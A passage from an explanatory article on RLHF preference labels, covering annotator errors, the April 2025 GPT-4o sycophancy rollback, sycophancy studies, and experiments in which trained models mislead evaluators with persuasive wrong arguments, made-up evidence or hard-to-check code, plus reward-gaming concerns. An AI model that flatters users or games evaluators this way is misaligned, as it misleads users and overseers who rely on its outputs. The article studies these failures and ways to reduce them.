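and the gap shrinks to log(0.70 / 0.30), or 0.85. If instead 10 per cent of the labels come from people who reverse their real preference, the recorded rate is

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

which gives the same gap of 0.85. A saboteur therefore does as much damage as two people who click at random.

The distortion is largest for the clearest pairs. If every honest annotator prefers A, the same share of random clicks keeps the recorded rate at 90 per cent and the reward gap at 2.20, however much better A is. The responses stay in the same order, though, which is enough for many purposes. Best-of-N would still choose A, and with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either response, the optimal policy would write A almost every time.

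A developer can identify annotators who give false labels by comparing different annotators' choices on the same pairs. On a pair like the one above, two honest annotators agree 62.5 per cent of the time. An honest annotator agrees with someone who clicks at random 50 per cent of the time, and with someone who reverses every choice 37.5 per cent of the time. Reversed choices are therefore easier to detect than random ones, provided that the developer pays for more than one annotator to judge enough of the pairs.

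### When more labels help

Collecting more labels helps against random clicks because they favor neither response. A developer needs about 12 honest labels for A's expected lead over an even split to reach two standard errors, or about 21 if a fifth of the labels are random. The random labels therefore raise the cost of labeling by three quarters, but A remains the expected winner.

Extra labels leave the gap at 0.85, however, because they only measure the 70 per cent more precisely. A pair on which honest people divide 70 to 30 would look identical. To recover the true gap, the developer has to know the error rate, perhaps from test items with known answers, and include it in the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that one choice in ten was random.

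Errors that lean the same way are a different matter. Suppose that 60 per cent of honest annotators prefer A, but a fifth of the labels come from contractors who all consult the same language model, which picks B because it is longer. The recorded share for A is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

The reward model now ranks B higher, and neither a million more labels nor majority voting would correct this. If the same number of labels had been random clicks, A would have kept a clear lead at 58 per cent. If the language model had picked A every time, the damage could have gone unnoticed. A's share would have risen to 68 per cent, and the group would have looked less divided than it was.

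The contractors' use of AI may well be of this kind, because answers from language models tend to resemble one another. In the drone survey, Xu and Malkin found that the suspected AI answers were closer to each other in meaning than the human ones, and the Mechanical Turk researchers, in their follow-up, called such text good but homogeneous. Neither study measured choices between responses. Still, a chatbot that grades responses for Project Lily could easily favor the phrasing that the reviewers are paid to remove, and would do so across thousands of ratings.

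The effect of a single saboteur depends on the size of the pool. The fourth contractor doubted that the bad choices made much difference because "hundreds of other people" were rating too, according to the full quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. This is right for a contractor who does one three-hundredth of the work, spread evenly over all kinds of prompt, since reversing all of that contractor's labels lowers the gap in the first example only from 1.10 to 1.09. But contractors with rare skills share their prompts with few others. If the saboteur is one of three people who label a specialised subject, the gap there drops to 0.34, and a second saboteur would reverse the order.

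### Why annotators cut corners

Money is the usual explanation. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that crowdworkers earn more if they finish more tasks, which gives them a reason to use a language model. Boredom seems to matter as well. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox about needing "a little boost" and feeling no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society. The saboteur was motivated by guilt about doing this kind of work at all. Higher pay might keep workers from cheating for money, but it would do little to prevent sabotage motivated by guilt.

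Preventing annotators from using AI does not necessarily make their work careful. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, fewer seemed to use AI, though they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent still may have. But 29.4 per cent of the responses were plainly poor. People answered open questions with "yes" or "no", or wrote "traffic jam" when asked about rules for handling data. Careless labels could even be better for a reward model than AI-generated ones, if their errors cancel out instead of leaning one way, but the developer is still paying for labels that don't reflect the annotator's judgement.

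One Project Lily reviewer described guidelines that changed or conflicted, which can make labels unreliable even when reviewers are careful. If a rule about emojis is reversed halfway through a project, reviewers who followed the old rule will disagree with those who followed the new one, and their labels will partly cancel out. The reporting contains no figures on whether this happened. Agreement on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 rose after a round of work that included clearer instructions for awkward cases, which is consistent with guidelines affecting label quality.

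*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that annotators have no bad intentions but that a developer has to pay for their effort. In the paper's setup, the developer offers a contract and the annotator then chooses a level of quality between 0 and 1. It is hard to decide what to pay for, because a preference usually has no true label to check it against. The finished model's performance is also a poor measure of one person's effort, because it arrives late, varies for other reasons and reflects everyone's labels.

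## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: how user approval led to flattery

Users, as well as paid annotators, can provide the judgements used to train a model. ChatGPT's users can rate responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and in April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as a reward when it trained a new version of GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and praised them even when it should have corrected them. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

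### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

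Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some responses that users reported. ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". These reports don't show how common such responses were, but OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

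### How a new reward weakened an old one

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals. These measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

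A signal can lose influence without changing at all, because what counts is its share of the total. In the simplest case, with a weight w on users' approval,

total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score

Suppose a candid response beats a flattering one by 1.0 on the main score but loses by 1.5 on approval. If w is 0.2, the candid response has the higher total score by 0.5. If w is 0.5, the flattering one leads by 0.25. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the optimal policy would flatter less than 1 per cent of the time at the lower weight and 92 per cent of the time at the higher one. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, but they show how a modest change in the mixture can reverse a model's behaviour.

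The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that any of the changes might have contributed to the flattery. According to Georgetown Law, an OpenAI model designer also said that the update's original system message had unintended effects. OpenAI's account describes no experiment that removed only the votes, so their role is plausible but unproven.

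### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts for skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. The update did well on these, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their votes, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new version. But the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both largely measured user approval, and someone who enjoys flattery will approve of it in a test as well as in the training data.

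Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. In a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) considered the biggest mistake to be overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. A vague complaint is hard to weigh against a good score, but the testers could notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure.

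OpenAI announced these changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy, improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
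- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Most of the list concerns testing and communication, and none of it rules out using user votes as a reward. OpenAI's first statement had also promised to refine its training techniques, but in July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not verify the fixes. The contractors in Project Lily later had instructions to steer ChatGPT away from flattery.

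### Users' votes and annotators' labels

A user who votes is judging one response to their own question and can have any reason for doing so. A paid annotator usually compares several responses under written guidelines, and the developer can check the work. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots in commercial use, describes three problems with votes. Users often gave no thumbs up to a useful clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict votes favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. Finally, the proportion of positive votes varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict votes from the activity instead of the quality of the response.

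The team found that predicted votes correlated well with its ordinary reward model, but decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning. It used them instead as an additional score for ranking candidates in rejection sampling. Two measures can agree on a model's current responses but diverge once the model is trained to maximise one of them, as in other cases of over-optimisation.

The GPT-4o episode is evidence about users' votes but provides little evidence about paid annotators, because OpenAI did not reveal what its main reward signal consisted of or how much of it came from human labels. Annotators may also be less prone to reward agreement if they don't share the user's belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they did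 not test this. The conjecture could also apply to some paid annotators, since Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 and Meta's annotators for Llama 2 wrote their own prompts.

### What annotators and reward models preferred

Annotators can favour sycophantic responses too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when users challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

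To test whether preference labels could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons made by Anthropic's crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability with the same sigmoid function as the Bradley–Terry model. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

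No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of preference, though not always the strongest. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. Training on these labels would therefore reward both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

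Another experiment tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions. For each one, the researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a response that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing response convincing, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response highest 45 per cent of the time.

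Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each agreeing response with the explained correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, and the paper calls the share of sycophantic choices "non-negligible". The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing responses did not flatter them. They mostly had to tell a true explanation from a persuasive false one, and failing at that is a different weakness from enjoying praise.

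Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N with up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy, changing an answer to suit the user and repeating the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. The researchers also ran best-of-N with 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the chosen responses were sycophantic, against about 25 per cent with an ideal reward model that always favoured the truth. The Claude 2 reward model therefore scored some sycophantic responses above truthful ones that were available.

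### How a slight preference grows

Training can greatly amplify a 6-percentage-point advantage for agreeable responses. If two responses are otherwise equal and people choose the agreeable one 56 per cent of the time, the reward gap is log(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24. Training then multiplies the starting odds of agreement by exp(0.24 / β). With β = 0.1, a model that agreed half the time would then agree 92 per cent of the time, and one that agreed 2 per cent of the time would reach 19 per cent. The effect is smaller when the starting model assigns a high probability to its own answer, as Shapira and colleagues point out, but it doesn't vanish.

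Their analysis shows that, at least under light optimisation, the effect of training on agreement depends on whether agreeing responses have the higher average score. This is determined by their average log-odds of winning, not by how often they win. Suppose that agreement wins 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the alternative is a very clear correction. Agreement still wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09, so light training would reduce it. A few corrections that almost everyone recognises can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

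For each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. On those prompts, the responses chosen by best-of-N became more sycophantic as N grew, while on the other prompts they became less sycophantic.

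These results make preference labels a credible cause of flattery, but agreeing with the user is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated users' valid claims from invalid ones. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user. The gap in the table, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more than the other response, minus the share in which it agreed less.

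| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The paid annotators in the table showed little or no preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, while the website's users showed a strong one. This fits the suspicion about users' votes, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. They add that a model could still learn to associate agreement in general with reward from comparisons in which agreement was right. They did not train a model on the labels,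 so they could not show whether this happens.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Length, like agreement, can win approval without making a response better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared concise and detailed answers from GPT-4 with a standard set of reference answers. People preferred the concise answers to the references 10.8 per cent of the time and the detailed ones 61.6 per cent. When the references were of similar length to the answers, the rates were 29.6 and 56.0 per cent. Matching the lengths removed about half of the gap between the two rates, and the rest may reflect useful detail.

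Formatting also affects which response annotators choose. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of responses that had divided annotators and found that people disagree about which formatting they prefer. A reward model trained on such labels learns to favor the more popular format, even for users who dislike it.

Confidence is more dangerous because it can hide errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked language models to answer the same kinds of prompts normally, cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, with instructions to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a subset carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error were:

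| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, although the researchers found the most there. A separate group also rated more assertive responses higher in overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. That correlation alone would not prove a bias, since better responses might also sound more confident, but the missed errors are stronger evidence of one.

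### Why voting fails and what can help

Hosking and colleagues had already combined four crowdworkers' judgements of each response by taking the most common answer. But voting makes the result worse when most people are likely to make the same mistake. If each annotator has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a false statement, a majority of five will notice it only 6 per cent of the time. If each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing a flattering response, a majority of five will choose it 68 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one remedy for sycophancy, but this should work only for misconceptions that most annotators can recognise.

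A developer who can measure a bias can instead correct for it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this for a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model. In simplified form, the researchers fit

P(answer preferred to baseline) = σ(quality difference + effect of length difference)

and then recalculate the probability with the length effect set to 0. If the quality difference is 0.4 and the length effect is 0.8, the win rate falls from 77 to 60 per cent. The same method could handle other measurable features, such as lists. It assumes that the developer wants to compare answers as if they were equally long, and extra length is sometimes worth having. In the experiment with GPT-4's concise answers, the correction raised the automated judge's win rate from 16.0 to 35.2 per cent, even further above the 10.8 per cent that people gave. That is a fault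 in a measure meant to predict people's choices, but less clearly one if those people were themselves swayed by length.

Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction for training. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep such responses from becoming more common than they were in the starting model. They did not train a model with this correction. It requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and the model being trained could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

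Changing the instructions can shift what annotators pay attention to. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who checked for specific errors before rating a response gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people told to use their own criteria. But the crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors were also following explicit instructions to check facts. Annotators also need the time and knowledge to verify what they are told to value.

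### Sycophancy in 2026

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objected was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but present in every post-trained model. This points to post-training as the source, but post-training also includes imitation of demonstrations, so the result does not show that preference labels are the cause.

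A user's wrong suggestion can still sway current reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer stopped favouring it after a user suggested a wrong one. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama, the rate was 51.0 per cent on a set of school mathematics questions and 11.7 per cent on a set of general questions. For a model of the same size from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate on the mathematics questions was 75.6 per cent.

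OpenAI had suspected that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found evidence for this in 14 models from several developers. Placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The experiment involved no training, so even with perfect preference labels, information about the user might still trigger some sycophancy.

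Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use. It drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 38,000 involved people asking what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these, but in 25 per cent of conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when people pushed back against Claude, twice the rate when they did not. Anthropic noted that people push back more often about relationships, in 21 per cent of conversations compared with 15 per cent elsewhere. But at those rates the additional pushback would raise sycophancy by only about half a percentage point, so most of the difference must have another cause, such as Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel.

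Language models did the grading in both of these studies. A classifier's labels for excessive praise may not match users' judgments, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that research on sycophancy does not examine how people perceive the responses.

Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations that reproduced the ways people push back. Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, but so much else had changed between the models that Anthropic could not say how much the new data contributed.

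Replacing human judges with a model helps only if the model's criteria are sound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rubrics for 20 appealing values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained for 1,000 steps with rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the rubrics favoured the opposite values.

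## Answers that annotators cannot check: the QuALITY and APPS experiment

An annotator who rewards flattery could often have recognised the better answer, but on harder tasks an annotator may have no way of telling which answer is better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, describes an early example in which a simulated robot was learning to grasp objects from people's choices between short video clips. The robot moved its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators' choices rewarded this as a successful grasp. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

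That worked because the researchers knew what the evaluators were missing. Someone who has to judge an argument about a long document, or a complicated program, usually lacks time or knowledge, which is harder to supply. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when a model trains on rewards that imitate such judgements. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

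### Three minutes for a long passage

The researchers chose two tasks with known right answers so that they could check people's verdicts. QuALITY is a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. For each question in the experiment, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established each right answer. In APPS, the model writes Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

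The researchers trained a separate model with 7 billion parameters for each task, first to imitate good answers and then with reinforcement learning. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, one trained on about 8,500 human verdicts on answers to such questions and the other on about 38,700 preferences from users of the public website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had judged programs by writing a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The correlation was only 0.49 when the reward used the full set of tests.

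New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. For QuALITY, 35 people from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had dropped applicants who were careless or blindly agreed with the model.

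### More approval without more right answers

Reinforcement learning barely improved the models' true accuracy, but evaluators approved of their outputs more often:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
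| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It shows increases of 24.1 percentage points for the first reward and 18.3 for programs, which are the figures in the paper's abstract.

The other two columns show roughly how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. Approving one more wrong program raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving one more right program raises the approval rate but lowers the error rate. On APPS both rates rose by about 14 points. If accuracy did not change, almost all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. The same calculation for the first QuALITY reward gives about 11 more wrong answers approved in every 100, and 5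 fewer right ones. Evaluators were then wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

Evaluators used their full three minutes on QuALITY with both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so less effort does not explain the decline. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, which means the decline did not come from a few people who were easily misled. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049.

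The outputs had changed in ways that made errors harder to catch with quick checks. Wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it made up. Wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. A detector based on the model's internal activations did little better than chance at finding them. But the same approach had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

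When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the gap between the reward and true correctness caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the reward model could not see

A typical reader needs about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators could only skim the passages. The researchers did not vary the time limit or compare people of different skill, and they asked only whether an output was right. We can therefore infer little from their results about specialists who have several hours, though the results may well apply to the casual users who vote on public websites.

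The reward raises a more serious doubt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code for their ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the QuALITY reward models never saw the passage. These models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but had almost no way to reward truth. The model being trained saw only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When the researchers reran the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

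They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both models, a newer Llama model that could process them, and prompts to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had gone from about 52 to about 50 in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Cuts had affected the APPS problems less, shortening about a third of them. The 384-token limit on programs might also have encouraged dense code that is hard for people to read.

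Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. They added that popular training software routinely cuts long texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on them in full. The paper mentioned neither choice and presented its set-up as standard practice.

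The critique does not change the finding that people with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. It undermines the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, because a developer would normally show the reward model the document. The experiment is better evidence about cases where the judge cannot see the relevant facts at all, as with the robot hand. Nobody asked people to judge the outputs of the corrected run, so it is unknown whether the 28 per cent of answers that were still wrong had become more persuasive.

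### An AI critic beside the annotator

If annotators miss errors, a developer can give them a model that also checks for errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such a model, CriticGPT, at OpenAI and described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, takes a question and an answer as input and outputs quotes from the answer with comments on what is wrong with them.

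Training a critic from human ratings has the same problem, because an annotator who cannot find a bug cannot tell that a critique has missed it. The researchers got around this by having each contractor add a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written and describe it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug they should have found. The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, and trained the critic against it in the usual way. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to check them against.

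At the end, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more trivial complaints and bugs that do not exist.

The contractors who reviewed code for comparison came from the pool that trained ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, five times the limit in the APPS experiment. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. The researchers attributed this first to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Giving annotators more time may therefore not be enough. On code with naturally occurring errors, annotators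 preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. However, that test set contained only errors that some annotator had already noticed, so it left out the unnoticed errors that matter most here.

Contractors also worked with the critic. They received its comments as a draft and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. These teams' critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, and about as complete as the critic's own. The teams reported fewer invented or trivial bugs than the critic, but more than people working alone.

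A critic that invents bugs can make labels less accurate even if it finds more real bugs than an unaided annotator. Suppose that 10 programs in 100 have a serious bug, and that an unaided annotator notices 4 of them and never flags a sound program, so 6 programs are mislabeled. A critic that finds 8 of the bugs but also invents one in every fifth sound program flags 26 programs, 18 of them wrongly. An annotator who always believes the critic mislabels 20 programs. The critic improves the labels only if the annotator can reject most of its mistakes, though checking a claim about a specific line is at least easier than searching the whole program.

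McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the response and the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases agreed that the response deserved a substantially lower rating. Second annotators without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" responses. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only responses that the critic had flagged, and some annotators may have been too ready to accept a confident criticism. Even so, the critic led people to hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI had already collected for training.

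Training a chatbot on the assisted labels was too expensive, so the study did not directly test whether they would produce a better model. The researchers assumed that catching more bugs would do so, and warned that a critic could also introduce its own consistent biases.

### Criteria instead of verdicts

An expert who has no time to judge thousands of responses can still write down in advance what a good one must contain. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, takes this approach. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to develop it, and it covers 5,000 conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a response meets.

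HealthBench measures finished models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train one. Each criterion j in a rubric has a weight w, and a grading model enters c = 1 if the response meets it and c = 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

reward = sum of w(j) × c(j) / sum of w(j)

The researchers gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. "Pitfalls", which name mistakes the response should avoid, had a weight of 0.9. A rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the key is a verifiable reward.

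A parent might ask about a two-month-old baby with a fever. The rubric might have one criterion of each kind: tell the parent to get urgent medical care (essential), explain how to take the temperature properly (important), use plain language (optional) and avoid suggesting aspirin (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. A response that tells the parent to get urgent care and does not suggest aspirin, but meets neither of the other criteria, scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. A response that meets every criterion except the essential one also scores 0.66, so training would reward the two equally.

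Gunjal and colleagues found such fixed weights brittle. They got their best results by showing the grading model the whole rubric and asking it for a single score from 1 to 10. The model can then treat a missing essential item as decisive, but the reward is harder to inspect. Both versions used group relative policy optimisation, with 16 responses to each prompt.

To compare sources of criteria, the researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The rubric rows use the single-mark version:

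| What the grading model had to go by | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| The prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics that a model derived from a good reference answer. Models also wrote most of the rubrics in the paper's other experiments, so the method does not depend on experts writing every criterion. It does seem to need some source of expert knowledge, because rubrics that a model wrote without the reference answer did about 4 points worse, which was hardly better than having the grader compare each response with the reference directly. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, also did worse than rubrics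 written for each prompt.

In the paper's main experiments, the same model, GPT-4o mini, graded responses in training and in the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well with that grader. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depend less on the grader because the questions have an answer key. The rubric method beat unaided marks from 1 to 10 by a relative 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

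Rubrics can also supplement a reward that a program computes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that some researchers use them in mathematics to penalise faulty reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. It also describes work in which combining answer checks with rubrics did better than using either alone.

### How far the grader and the rubric can be trusted

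The experts write the criteria, but a model applies them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' and found that the model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* reports that, on 34 criteria that applied across many conversations, GPT-4.1 ranked in the top half of the physicians on every theme.

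This is good evidence that the grader can stand in for a typical physician on responses like those in the comparison. But the grader and physicians could still make the same mistakes. A model trained against the grader could also learn to produce responses that the grader overrates, which may be rare in the sample that physicians checked. Rubrics do help weak graders. Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions. Graders of every size picked out the approved answer more reliably with a rubric, and the smallest improved most.

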